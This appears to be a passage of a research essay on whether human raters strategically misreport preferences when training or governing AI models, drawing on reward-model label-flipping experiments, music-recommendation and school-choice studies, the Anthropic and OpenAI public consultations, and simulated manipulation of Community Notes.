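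The raters' judgements of particular chatbots were less settled. Kirk and colleagues had them score four chatbots from 0 to 100 and rank the same four in one sitting. The chatbot with the highest score was also ranked first in 69% of trials. Guessing would produce 25%, so the raters clearly had preferences. But in nearly a third of trials, the winner depended on whether the developer used the scores or the ranking. Some of these trials were presumably near-ties.

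### What unstable labels do to a reward model

Wu also trained reward models on about 160,000 comparisons after flipping some of the labels at random. The average gap in score between preferred and rejected replies halved when he flipped 16% of the labels for a small model and 33% for a larger one. With 10% flipped, the small model's accuracy in picking the preferred reply fell by less than one percentage point, so a developer who checked only accuracy would miss the change in the gap.

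A smaller gap isn't necessarily harmful. If every gap halved, the developer could get the same policy by halving the weight of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Wu's other test is more informative because it depends only on the order of the scores. He had each reward model pick the best of up to 64 replies, and judged its picks with a model trained on the original labels. The benefit of choosing this way shrank as he flipped more labels, and disappeared at 50%, where the labels are effectively random.

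Flipping the 30% of pairs that were hardest to tell apart did much more damage than flipping the easiest 30%. This is worrying because raters probably have the least settled views on close pairs. But someone who guesses gets only about half of such pairs wrong, whereas Wu reversed every one. He also chose the flipping rates himself, so the swap experiment doesn't measure how many labels in a real dataset are unstable.

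### How little honesty adds

Suppose the rater who wanted a bluntness of 8 has no settled view after all, and says 3 on Monday and 9 on Tuesday. With the other raters at 2 and 5, the median is 3 on Monday and 5 on Tuesday. The median still gives him no reason to lie, but he had none anyway, and the result depends on his mood.

Adding raters would average out their moods, but it wouldn't remove an effect of wording that pushes most people the same way. The two reactor prompts had average harm scores of 79.6 and 64.7. If they make the same request, whoever wrote them moved the average by about 15 points through wording alone, more than any one of 100 raters could have. Strategyproofness doesn't prevent this, because it only limits what raters can gain by lying.

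A small group with firm views also gains influence when everyone else is guessing. Suppose a developer asks 1,000 people to choose between two answers about a local planning dispute. Nine hundred have no opinion and pick at random, while 100 belong to a campaign that favours answer A. Answer A gets 550 votes on average and wins more than 99.9% of the time. Strategyproofness doesn't prevent this, because a majority vote between two options is already strategyproof and the campaigners voted honestly. The developer would learn more by adding a "no opinion" button, which would reveal that only 100 people had a view. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend such a button for other reasons.

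Strategyproof rules are still useful when raters know what they want. These raters are also the most likely to lie to get it, so a developer consulting the public on abortion has more reason to worry about strategic ratings than one asking people to rate greetings.

### Why labels alone can't reveal a strategy

A strategic rater labels as if she had different tastes, so her labels follow the same statistical pattern as those of an honest rater with those tastes. Collecting more labels doesn't help the developer tell the two apart. For example, someone who slightly prefers warm replies but picks them every time gives the same labels as someone who strongly prefers them.

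Noisy ratings can look strategic. In the Borda example with four answers, one rater made his favourite win by giving two false labels, C over A and D over A. A rater with no opinion on those two comparisons would give the same two labels by chance a quarter of the time.

Random variation in a rater's choices can also hide strategy. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a rater who prefers one kind of reply by a gap of 1 chooses it about 73 times in 100 if she answers honestly. If she deliberately reverses one label in ten, she chooses it about 68 times. Chance alone often moves the count by four or five, about as much as her reversals do.

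Filtering out inconsistent raters could even make matters worse, because a strategist who sticks to her plan is very consistent. Suppose one rater in ten is strategic, and the developer drops the least consistent half. If all the strategists remain, their share doubles to one in five.

### Questions that would separate the two

Repeating questions is the cheapest way to measure noise. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each rater's questions, with at least 20 others in between, until each rater has answered 15 to 20 questions twice. In their example, this adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. Rewording some questions and reversing the order of the two replies would show whether the rater responds to the content or to the presentation. However, these checks don't detect raters who misreport their preferences strategically and consistently.

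To detect strategic rating, the developer has to change raters' incentive to lie while keeping the questions the same. It could randomly split raters into two groups and truthfully tell one that it will take the mean of their reports and the other that it will take the median. Three raters would respond as follows on the bluntness scale.

| Rater | Report if told "mean" | Report if told "median" |
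|---|---|---|
| Honest, wants 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Strategic, wants 8 | 10 | 8 |
| No settled view | Varies | Varies equally |

Noise affects both groups alike, so extra reports of 0 and 10 in the "mean" group would point to exaggeration. Suppose 5% of people sincerely want 0 or 10, and a tenth of the rest exaggerate to an end of the scale when it benefits them. Extreme reports would make up 14.5% of the "mean" group's reports and 5% of the other group's, and about 150 raters per group would give the developer an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If only one in fifty exaggerated, the developer would need about 2,400 per group.

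The test works only if raters understand the rule, believe the developer and care about the result. Telling raters about the mean might also prompt some of them to exaggerate, so the test measures how raters behave when they know the rule, which most contractors don't.

A developer could instead vary the stakes, by telling some raters that their answers will train a chatbot they will use and others that the answers are only for research. If the research group exaggerated less, that would suggest the other group was answering strategically, though the research group might also have taken less care. Asking some questions twice in both groups would help to distinguish these explanations, because careless raters contradict themselves more often, and raters who only stopped answering strategically wouldn't necessarily do so.

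## People gaming song recommendations and school places

Researchers have run an experiment of this kind on music listeners, varying what they told people about the rule and the stakes. Economists have also studied how parents in Boston ranked schools when an honest ranking could lose their child a place. Many people in both settings adjusted their reports to get what they wanted, but they had more to gain than a paid rater does, and they knew more about how to get it.

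### An experiment with a music player

A music service learns people's tastes from what they play, skip and like. Suppose a listener enjoys a novelty Christmas song but doesn't want to hear more like it. If she clicks "like", the service will replace her next five songs, each of which she would have rated 6 out of 10, with Christmas songs she would rate 2. She would lose 5 × (6 − 2) = 20 points of enjoyment, so she doesn't click, although she likes the song. If she were about to delete the app, she would have no reason to withhold the click, because it wouldn't affect what she hears.

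Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, tested whether people think ahead in this way. They built a music player with buttons to like, dislike, skip and restart songs, and recruited 750 people online to use it for two five-minute sessions. They analysed data from 657 of them, excluding those who had technical problems, failed attention checks or behaved very unusually. The player always chose songs at random, so any difference between groups had to come from what the researchers told them.

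They told half the participants that the player would learn their tastes and recommend music to them at the end. They told the other half that the study was about the tastes of the general public. Before the second session, they also gave each participant one of three messages at random:

- the algorithm would now pay more attention to likes and dislikes;
- it would now pay more attention to how long people listened to each song;
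- participants should behave as they would on Spotify or Pandora.

People who heard that likes mattered liked or disliked 11.7 songs on average, while those who heard that listening time mattered liked or disliked only 6.4. The third group's average was about halfway between. Promising people recommendations also led them to give 3.6 more likes and dislikes, skip three more songs within the first five seconds, and click the player's other controls about seven more times. The promise added 4.7 likes and dislikes among people who used music services more than once a week, but only 1.5 among the rest. That makes sense if frequent listeners care more about good recommendations.

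These effects are large for a few words of instruction. But someone who clicks "like" on twelve songs she enjoys instead of six isn't lying, and the researchers couldn't count false likes because they didn't separately ask what people thought of each song.

It is also unclear why the messages worked. If people changed their clicks only to get better recommendations, the messages should have had a larger effect on those who expected recommendations, but Cen and colleagues found no clear sign of this. Participants may have been acting out of habit, or trying to help by concentrating on whatever the researchers seemed to be measuring. Cen and colleagues reply that people gave fewer likes after the message about listening time, which didn't mention likes. But those people could still have been trying to help, by concentrating on listening time instead. The effect of promising recommendations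 is better evidence of planning ahead, because each participant heard only one description of the study and would have struggled to guess what the researchers hoped to see.

Some participants described giving false ratings. One hated a Blink-182 song but gave it a thumbs-up, hoping to hear more punk. Another clicked "like" on YouTube for things they disliked and "dislike" for things they enjoyed, so that the site couldn't work out their tastes. When the researchers asked whether people ever tried to "talk" to their algorithms or "hide" things from them, about 47% described doing so on real platforms, 28% did not, and the remaining answers were unclear. The 47% is a rough figure, because ChatGPT sorted the answers and its totals varied widely over ten attempts. It also includes people who browse privately or keep several accounts, which hides information without falsifying any rating.

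Many of these listeners were trying to help the service learn their tastes. They gave misleading ratings because they had only one button to say both "I like this song" and "play me more like it". Separate buttons would remove much of the reason for misleading ratings.

### Changing what other people see

Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2025), in *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, surveyed 100 American users of social media, streaming and music services. Sixty-eight had deliberately interacted with something to get more recommendations like it, and 62 had avoided interacting with something to see less of it. Thirty-two had done one or the other to influence what other people saw.

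Most of the 20 who had interacted with something for this purpose wanted to promote people they liked or supported. One liked, shared, saved and commented on a TikTok video because the woman in it was raising money and had asked for help reaching more people. Others didn't click on sensational news because they didn't want to spread it. A few of the answers don't fit the question well, such as one from a user who refuses to engage with politics, so the true number may be below 32. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025) describes earlier research in which TikTok users changed whom they followed and what they shared, partly to resist what they saw as the suppression of marginalised groups.

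Such behaviour can work because many services predict one person's tastes from those of similar people. Fedorova and colleagues study a case where most users like popular items and a minority like niche ones. The service has too little data to detect the minority's tastes, so it recommends popular items to everyone. If some mainstream users pretend to like a niche item, the service can learn that the item matters and recommend it to the people who want it. If they pretend too much, the service will mistake them for niche users. Within that limit, the minority gets better recommendations and nobody gets worse ones.

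They also simulated this with reading records from the book site Goodreads. They added niche books to the records of 80% of the users who mainly read bestsellers, then trained a small language model to recommend books. Recommendations for the targeted niche readers improved, with little effect on the model's overall accuracy. A real campaign is unlikely to recruit 80% of bestseller readers, but the result shows that false reports can also make a shared system serve people better, unlike in the rhyming trick, where one liar ruined a shared model for ten honest raters.

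### How Boston parents learned to hide their first choice

Until 2005, Boston asked families to rank up to five public schools and used the rankings to assign most places. Children had higher priority at a school if they had a sibling there or, for half the seats, if they lived nearby, and a lottery broke ties. The city first filled each school with children who had ranked it first, in order of priority. It then gave any remaining seats to children who had ranked the school second, and so on, and never took back a seat it had already assigned.

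Suppose three schools, Oak, Elm and Ash, have one seat each. Ava and Ben both prefer Oak, then Elm, then Ash. Cara prefers Elm, then Oak, then Ash. Ava has the highest priority at Oak because she lives next to it, and Ben has the highest priority at Elm because his sister goes there.

If all three families are honest, Ava gets Oak and Cara gets Elm in the first round. Ben would have beaten Cara for the seat at Elm, but it is taken by the time the city looks at second choices, so he goes to Ash. If his parents list Elm first instead of his real first choice, he gets Elm.

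| Child | Old rule, everyone honest | Old rule, Ben's parents list Elm first | New rule, everyone honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ava | Oak | Oak | Oak |
| Ben | Ash | Elm | Elm |
| Cara | Elm | Ash | Ash |

*Changing the Boston School Choice Mechanism* (Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and colleagues, 2006) found that Boston parents knew about this problem. The school department's own guide suggested that parents consider less popular schools to improve their chance of getting a "first choice". At a public hearing, one parent described having to tell callers, "don't make your first choice your first choice." A volunteer organisation, the West Zone Parents Group, recommended either ranking a school with spare places first or following a popular first choice with a safe second one. Its members emailed each other about which schools were becoming popular and how many places siblings would take.

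The rankings show the same behaviour. Listing a school second is pointless if first choices will fill it. The Lyndon, a popular elementary school with 50 seats, had 151 children who ranked it first but only 45 who ranked it second. The other schools in its zone had a combined 839 first-place rankings and 655 second-place rankings. Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues couldn't observe families' true preferences, and families may simply have either loved some popular schools or been indifferent to them. But the gap was generally larger at schools that had been oversubscribed the year before, as one would expect if parents were checking last year's numbers.

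Other parents didn't know how the rule worked or which schools were full. The Timilty, a middle school open to the whole city, had 263 seats and 618 children who ranked it first. Another 924 children ranked it second or third and had no chance of getting in. Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues suggest that parents applying to citywide schools made this mistake more often because they had no neighbourhood group to advise them.

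In the 2001–02 school year, 2,910 of 15,135 children (19%) ranked oversubscribed schools both first and second. Of these, 782 (about 27%) got none of the schools on their list, compared with under 2% of the other children. Much of this gap must come from applying to popular schools at all, rather than from wasting the second choice. When the economists reran the assignment without the wasted choice, only 63 of the 782 got a school they had listed. If the families had instead dropped their first choice, 308 would have got one. The proven harm from this mistake is therefore small, but it is only part of the total, because most other mistakes can't be detected without knowing a family's true preferences.

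The economists, who had been advising the city since 2003, favoured changing the rule. In July 2005 the Boston School Committee voted to replace it with deferred acceptance, which is strategyproof for families. Under this rule, a school holds its seats for applicants only provisionally. In the example, Oak turns Ben away in favour of Ava, so he applies to Elm and displaces Cara. He loses nothing by trying for Oak first. Cara does worse than she did under the old rule, when she benefited from the honesty of Ben's parents. Boston's superintendent also argued on behalf of parents like Ben's, saying that a strategyproof rule "levels the playing field".

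Making honesty safe had only a small downside in Boston. When the economists applied the new rule to the old rankings, the share of elementary school children who got their stated first choice fell from 77.9% to 73.7%, and many of those stated choices weren't the families' real first choices. Such a rule is possible despite the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem because families' preferences are restricted. Ben's parents, for example, care only about where Ben goes, so they are indifferent between any two assignments that send him to Elm.

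### Misreporting when honesty is the best strategy

Some people misreport even when they can't gain by it. New doctors in the United States get their hospital training posts, called residencies, through a version of deferred acceptance that is strategyproof for them. In *An experimental investigation of preference misrepresentation in the residency match*, Rees-Jones and Skowronek (2018) tested 1,714 medical students just after they had submitted their real rankings.

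The students ranked five imaginary hospital programmes, which would pay gift cards worth $50, $25, $15, $10 and $7.50 to those who got in. Anyone who didn't get into a programme received $5. The researchers said they would use the same method as the real match, so the best strategy was to list all five programmes from the highest payment to the lowest. But 23.3% of the students didn't do this. Most of these students put the programmes in a different order, and the others left some out.

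The students who misreported earned $18.20 on average, while those who gave the best ranking earned $22.80. Part of this difference came from bad luck. The researchers had randomly assigned each student an imaginary test score, and students with low scores earned less and misreported more often. Among students with similar scores, those who misreported still tended to earn less.

The test can't show directly how many students misreported their preferences in the real match, but misreporting in the test and in the match seem to be related. A third of the students who admitted misreporting in the match also misreported in the test, compared with 22.6% of the others. In *Misunderstanding the Match*, Schnapp, Ulrich and colleagues (2020) surveyed students at one medical school. 63% said that how competitive they thought they were would influence their ranking at least moderately, although it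 shouldn't matter under a strategyproof rule.

Evidence also comes from a real application process, Israel's match for graduate programmes in psychology, where applicants could rank a funded place and an unfunded place in the same programme separately. Hassidim, Romm and Shorrer (2020), in *The Limits of Incentives in Economic Matching Procedures*, found that applicants often claimed to prefer the unfunded place. Perhaps they hoped to look more attractive by asking for less. An earlier version of the study, *Strategic Behavior in a Strategy Proof Environment*, says that the organisers had explained in numerous ways that honesty was safe.

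Rees-Jones and Shorrer (2023), in *Behavioral Economics in Education Market Design*, report that in experiments such mistakes persist despite advice, training and experience. They list many possible explanations, and economists haven't settled on one. People may follow a rule of thumb from other competitions, such as not wasting a first choice on something out of reach, or they may have trouble thinking through what would happen after each possible rejection. They may also dislike being turned down by their first choice so much that they would rather not list it. In that case they aren't confused, because the rule is strategyproof only for people who care only about where they end up, not how they ranked it.

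In Rees-Jones and Skowronek's test, students who had taken advice from the match's official website were 12 percentage points more likely to give the best ranking. This doesn't prove the advice helped, because better-informed students may be more likely to read the website. Rees-Jones and Shorrer still recommend strategyproof rules, partly because such rules let organisers give advice that is both simple and true.

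A developer who switched from the mean to the median should therefore expect some raters to go on exaggerating. Their exaggeration would also affect a test that compares raters who are told the mean is used with raters who are told the median is used. In the earlier example, exaggeration raised the share of extreme reports from 5% to 14.5% in the "mean" group. If a quarter of the exaggerators misunderstood the median and still exaggerated under it, the share in the "median" group would be about 7.4%. The gap between the groups would shrink from 9.5 points to about 7, and the developer would underestimate how many people were trying to game the ratings.

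### What paid raters lack

A personal stake, knowledge of the rule, influence over the result, and repeated play help to explain why people acted strategically in these settings. Paid raters usually have little of any of these.

| Condition | Song recommendations | Boston's old school rule | Paid rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal stake | The listener hears the result | The family's child attends the school | Pay, and perhaps later use of the model |
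| Knowledge of the rule | Rough, but widespread | Published rule and last year's figures | Guidelines for rating, but little about how the developer combines ratings |
| Influence over the result | Large, over her own songs | Large, over one child's place | Usually tiny |
| Repeated play | Constant, with visible results | A few times per family, with advice from other parents | Many ratings, but no visible results |

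The music experiment is the best evidence about personal stakes because the researchers deliberately varied them. Participants became more active when they expected recommendations. A contractor may well use the chatbot she helps to train, so she may have some personal stake in it, but that stake is usually small compared with her pay.

Knowledge mainly determines whether a false report succeeds. Parents who knew which schools would fill up could use the old Boston rule to their advantage, but many who applied to the Timilty wasted a choice. The example of the medical students shows that people may misreport even when they misunderstand the rule. So a contractor who knows nothing about how the developer uses her ratings could still try to influence the model, but she would be less likely to succeed.

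People sometimes try to sway a result even when they have little influence over it. Almost a third of the people in Fedorova and colleagues' survey had tried to change what others saw, though one person's likes rarely make much difference on a large platform. People also vote in elections that a single vote won't decide. A rater with strong political views might likewise distort her ratings, even in a pool of 10,000 raters.

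Repetition helps people learn what works only if they can see the results. A listener who likes one punk song can soon tell whether the service plays more. A Boston family ranked schools only a few times, but it could learn from other parents, including one who had been through the process 12 times with four children. A contractor may rate thousands of answers for a model that might not come out for months, and never find out whether her choices affected it.

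Repetition also gives people a reason to give up something now for a benefit later. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, works out when this is worthwhile. Suppose a viewer watches gossip for 10 minutes whenever she opens it and lectures for 4, although she gets more out of the lectures. A service that maximises viewing time will keep offering her gossip unless she opens it less than 40% of the time. She loses some enjoyment each time she refuses, so refusing is worthwhile only if she cares enough about what she will see later. Shirali shows that even a signal that takes a little effort, such as an extra click to show disinterest, can greatly reduce how far ahead she has to look. A contractor who is paid by the task and will never use the model gets no such later benefit.

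The comparison therefore fits the lack of known strategic misreporting among paid raters. It is also another reason not to assume that people with more at stake, such as members of the public whom a developer consults on a model's rules, will also report honestly. But it can't show which of the four conditions matters most, because paid rating differs from the other settings in all four. Only the music experiment varied any of the conditions separately, and it varied only stakes and knowledge.

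The comparison is weakest when many people share the result. A listener who gives false likes mostly changes her own playlist, and a Boston family wanted a place for one child. Raters who train a single chatbot help choose something everyone will use. Each rater has less reason to game the result, but a successful lie affects many more people. A good strategyproof rule is also harder to find, because raters can disagree about every aspect of the same model. A chatbot that adapted to each user's ratings separately would be much more like the music player. Its users would probably give misleading ratings quite often, but this would mainly affect their own answers.

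## Public votes on how a model should behave

A member of the public who helps choose a chatbot's rules is more like a Boston parent than a contractor, because she gives her own opinion, may know that it could shape a model, and may use that model for years. Anthropic and OpenAI have each consulted about 1,000 people on such rules, and neither company mentions looking for strategic answers in its account. Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X, gives a better idea of what organised raters could do when anyone can join and the subject is politics.

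### Anthropic's public constitution

In 2023 the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked members of the American public to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" (Anthropic, *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process*, 2023). According to *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024), a survey company recruited 1,002 adults to match the population on age, gender, income and geography. The researchers screened out people who had never read about or discussed generative AI, because an earlier trial without this filter had produced poor data.

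Participants used Polis, an online tool in which people vote "Agree", "Disagree" or "Pass / Unsure" on short statements and add their own. The researchers made everyone cast 30 votes before adding a statement, to discourage duplicates and nonsense. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 votes each.

Moderators then cut the list to 275 statements. They removed duplicates, insults and nonsense, but also requests that this kind of training couldn't meet, such as "The AI should report illegal activity." Polis sorted the participants into two groups according to how they had voted, and the researchers gave each statement a score:

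share of group A who agree × share of group B who agree

If 90% of each group supports a statement, it scores 0.81. If 95% of the larger group and 30% of the smaller group support it, it scores only 0.29, although about 72% of all participants agree with it. The score therefore lets a sizeable minority block what the majority wants, so *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a law paper, is only partly right to call the process a kind of majority rule.

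The researchers kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's existing constitution, which put the cut-off score at 0.723. They merged statements that repeated an idea and reworded the rest as instructions, such as "Choose the response that is most respectful." They then trained two models that differed only in which constitution they followed.

The two models did equally well on tests of language and maths, and people who tried both found no significant difference in helpfulness. The model with the public constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, including disability, which only the public constitution mentions. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, this model explained why scientists think it was real, while the other declined to answer. So the public's votes changed a trained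 model, although the researchers had no direct measure of how well it followed the principles.

### What a bloc of voters could have done

The paper's main text doesn't describe any check for coordinated or strategic voting, but the researchers published the anonymised votes, so others could look for it.

A few people could have affected whether a single statement got in. The 275 statements averaged at most about 139 votes each, and roughly 50 of those would have come from the smaller group. Suppose 81 of 90 voters in the larger group and 41 of 50 in the smaller one agree with a statement. Its score is 0.9 × 0.82 = 0.74, which is enough to get in. If five of the smaller group's supporters vote "Disagree" instead, the score falls to 0.9 × 0.72 = 0.65, which is too low, although overall support falls only from 87% to 84%.

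Supporters of a statement might vote against it to make room for one they like more, since only 95 ideas could be included. To do this well, they would have needed to know which statements were close to the cut-off, which the researchers seem to have chosen after the vote. They would also have needed to find each other among 1,002 people whom a survey company had recruited separately. Most participants had little reason to try, since they largely agreed. On the median statement, the shares agreeing and disagreeing differed by 75 percentage points.

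The researchers could have removed most of this incentive with almost no downside by announcing a fixed cut-off in advance. Each statement would then pass or fail on its own votes, so nobody could help a favourite by voting against its rivals. One loophole would remain, because Polis uses people's votes to decide which group they belong to. Someone from the larger group could vote like the smaller group on most statements to be counted as one of its members, then vote for the larger group's favourite.

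Moderating and merging statements limited another tactic, flooding the vote with copies of one idea. But it also gave the researchers more influence over the constitution than any participant had. They tried to reduce that influence by setting the moderation criteria in advance and having several people merge statements independently.

### OpenAI's survey on its Model Spec

In August 2025, OpenAI used a consultation to revise its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries. Each participant saw between 5 and 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible replies to each, and explained the ranking. Participants didn't vote on the Model Spec itself.

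OpenAI had a model rank the same replies according to the Spec, and people agreed with it about 80% of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Researchers and a reasoning model turned the disagreements into proposed changes, and OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. The news site LLMBase reports that the update affected the guidelines on generating political content (*OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update*, 2025). OpenAI's post doesn't measure how the update changed a model's behaviour.

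The post doesn't list strategic answers among the survey's many limitations, and it mentions no check for them. It also doesn't mention whether participants knew that their rankings could change the Spec. If they didn't, they had little reason to answer strategically. Even if they did know, they would have struggled to influence the Spec by misreporting their preferences, because they couldn't choose the prompts and would have had to guess what rule somebody might infer from their rankings. The internal review was a further obstacle. OpenAI considered, for example, whether a more permissive rule could enable manipulation on a mass scale, and it was less willing to change the Spec's most basic rules than its lower-level ones.

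These protections made it hard for participants to steer the result, whether honestly or dishonestly. OpenAI acknowledges that it never asked them afterward whether the proposed changes were what they had meant. A company that wanted to give the public a binding say would have to make the link between votes and rules clearer, which would also make the process easier to game.

OpenAI seems to want to keep collecting public feedback of this kind, since its *Our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says the company is investing in it.

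### How a group gains when scores are averaged

The same survey, described in *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), also asked participants how much they cared about particular criteria for a reply, on a scale from −10 (the model should avoid this) to +10 (the model should do this). The researchers average the ratings for each criterion and multiply the result by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. A reply's score is the sum of these figures for all the criteria it meets, divided by the highest possible sum.

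One real criterion was that an answer about universal basic income should take a clear side instead of giving a balanced summary. Suppose 16 people rate this criterion. Ten mildly prefer balance and would honestly rate it −3, while the other six would like the model to take a side and would honestly rate it +4. The fourth root of 16 is 2, so the criterion adds twice its average rating to a reply's score before the final division.

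| Ratings | Average | Effect on a reply that takes a side |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone is honest | −0.375 | −0.75 |
| Two of the six report +10 | +0.375 | +0.75 |
| All six report +10 | +1.875 | +3.75 |
| All six report +10 and the other ten report −10 | −2.5 | −5 |

Two exaggerators are enough to turn a penalty into a bonus. They don't need to coordinate, because each one raises the average by exaggerating, whatever the others do. If everybody exaggerates, the majority wins again. The median would be −3 in every row except the last, so the six would gain nothing.

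People have a similar opportunity to game rankings. Hitzig and colleagues combined individual rankings into one by averaging each reply's positions, which amounts to a Borda count.

No one has shown that participants did either of these things. The researchers present the scores as a way to diagnose how models differ and study disagreement, so a participant who exaggerated would have changed a research dataset but not necessarily a chatbot. They also released the ratings, which could serve as a baseline. If OpenAI announced that such scores would decide a model's rules, and the share of extreme ratings then rose sharply, that would be a reason to suspect strategic rating.

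### Agreement across groups on Community Notes

Community Notes lets users of X attach short corrections to misleading posts. Other users rate each proposed note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, and the system publishes only notes that people with different views find helpful. Unlike the AI companies' participants, these raters can volunteer and choose which notes to rate. Many notes are about politics, so plenty of people care which ones appear.

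The system tries to explain each rating, which it records as 1, 0.5 or 0, with the formula

average rating + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)

It estimates everyone's viewpoint from past ratings, as a position on a single line that usually corresponds to political orientation. It publishes a note if the estimated helpfulness is above 0.4. Suppose raters at −0.5 all give a note 1 and raters at +0.5 all give it 0. The formula attributes this to slant, and predicts that a rater in the middle would give it 0.5. If the average rating plus a typical rater's leniency comes to 0.3, the note's helpfulness is only 0.2, and it stays hidden. If both sides give it 0.9 on average, its helpfulness is 0.6, and it appears. (The real system also pulls its estimates towards zero, which matters most when there are few ratings.)

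A thousand more supporters from one side therefore do little to help a note. But a group can create accounts that appear to come from both sides. In *Gaming Consensus*, Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026) tested this on a copy of the system, using X's public data. They simulated 100 accounts, gave each a target viewpoint, and had it rate 100 existing notes as a person with that viewpoint would. The system gave the accounts viewpoint scores from −0.4 to 0.4. These accounts could all rate one note as helpful, and the system would count this as agreement across the political divide.

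Fewer than ten ratings could have pushed up to 10.7% of below-average notes over the threshold, if accounts could fall anywhere from −1 to 1. Within the range that the simulated accounts reached, the figure is 7.0%. Most of the vulnerable notes had started fairly close to the threshold, and the system had rated none of them clearly unhelpful.

Selvam and colleagues also found that rating a note "Not Helpful" can raise its score. Suppose all of a note's raters so far are at −0.5 and gave it 1 (helpful). If someone at −1 gives it 0 (not helpful), a straight line through these points rises steeply, so the system may infer that people at higher positions would like the note even more. A user who wants the note to appear could do better by rating it unhelpful, so the rule is not strategyproof even for one person with one account.

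The attack would be cheap. Each account needs a verified phone number, which costs about $3 a month, and each rating costs about five cents in labor. Selvam and colleagues estimate that ten accounts and ten votes would cost $30.50. This seems to leave out the 100 ratings needed first to establish each account's viewpoint, which would add $50 for the ten accounts.

These estimates cover only the core of the system. X also looks for accounts that repeatedly rate the same notes together, and checks whether a note still does well without the most active raters. As part of the research, X added a defence that recalculates each note's score using only ratings requested from contributors, and holds the note back if the two scores differ too much. If the system requested ratings from a random 1% of users for each note, an attacker would need about 1,000 accounts to get ten of them into the sample.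 The accounts would cost $3,000, and establishing their viewpoints another $5,000. The hundredfold increase comes from a formula, not from observing real attackers. Several of the researchers work for X's parent company.

Raters can also try to block good notes. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, ran X's published code on 10,750 simulated raters. When about 12% of them consistently marked down every note they thought helpful, the system published no helpful notes at all. It normally ignores raters who often disagree with the final verdicts, but this many bad raters changed the verdicts. Blocking every helpful note this way would take about 1,300 people, far more than promoting one note. Even when every rater was honest, the system failed to publish more than 40% of the helpful notes under realistic conditions.

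Both studies are simulations, so they show only what raters could do. Truong and colleagues do cite reports of users marking notes down for political reasons. But a partisan may honestly find a correction to her own side unhelpful, and her rating would look the same as a strategic one.

### Preparing early

Selvam and colleagues say they wanted to find weaknesses before anyone exploited them. The same reason applies to studying strategic raters, and it is fairly strong for public consultations. A developer that waits for a confirmed case may wait too long, because strategic votes look like sincere ones. It would then be changing the rules after some groups had learned to take advantage of them. The votes it had already collected would also be a poor guide to what people wanted, a problem economists had when they studied the old rankings in Boston.

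As consultations become more influential, they will create more of the conditions that led parents and music listeners to act strategically. If a company publishes its voting rule, consults people every year and changes its model accordingly, campaigners will be able to see which tactics work.

This doesn't mean the company should start with a strategyproof rule. Suppose it holds an open online vote on whether its chatbot should express opinions about abortion, in a country with 100 million adults. Fifteen thousand ordinary people vote, and they split 60 to 40 against. A campaign with 5,000 members then votes in favour and wins by 11,000 votes to 9,000. As in the planning dispute, the vote was already strategyproof and everyone voted honestly. If the company instead invited 1,000 adults at random, there would be about a 5% chance of inviting any campaigners. Creating fake accounts would not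 improve the campaign's chances, provided the company checked that each participant was the person it had invited.

Sampling and identity checks protect better against organised campaigns and fake accounts than a strategyproof rule does. X made a similar choice when it kept a rule that people can manipulate but made manipulation harder. But strict identity checks exclude some honest people, and a survey company's panel is not a true random sample because its members chose to take surveys.

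However, sampling doesn't address the six people who wanted the chatbot to take a side, who could all be real, properly invited participants acting alone. It also makes exaggeration more rewarding, because one person in 1,000 has far more influence over the result than one in a million. The developer can remove that incentive only through how it combines the answers. Following one participant chosen at random would remove it but greatly reduce social welfare. Asking for a yes or no on each proposal, with a cut-off announced in advance, would remove it with a smaller loss of welfare, but would treat mild and strong opinions alike.
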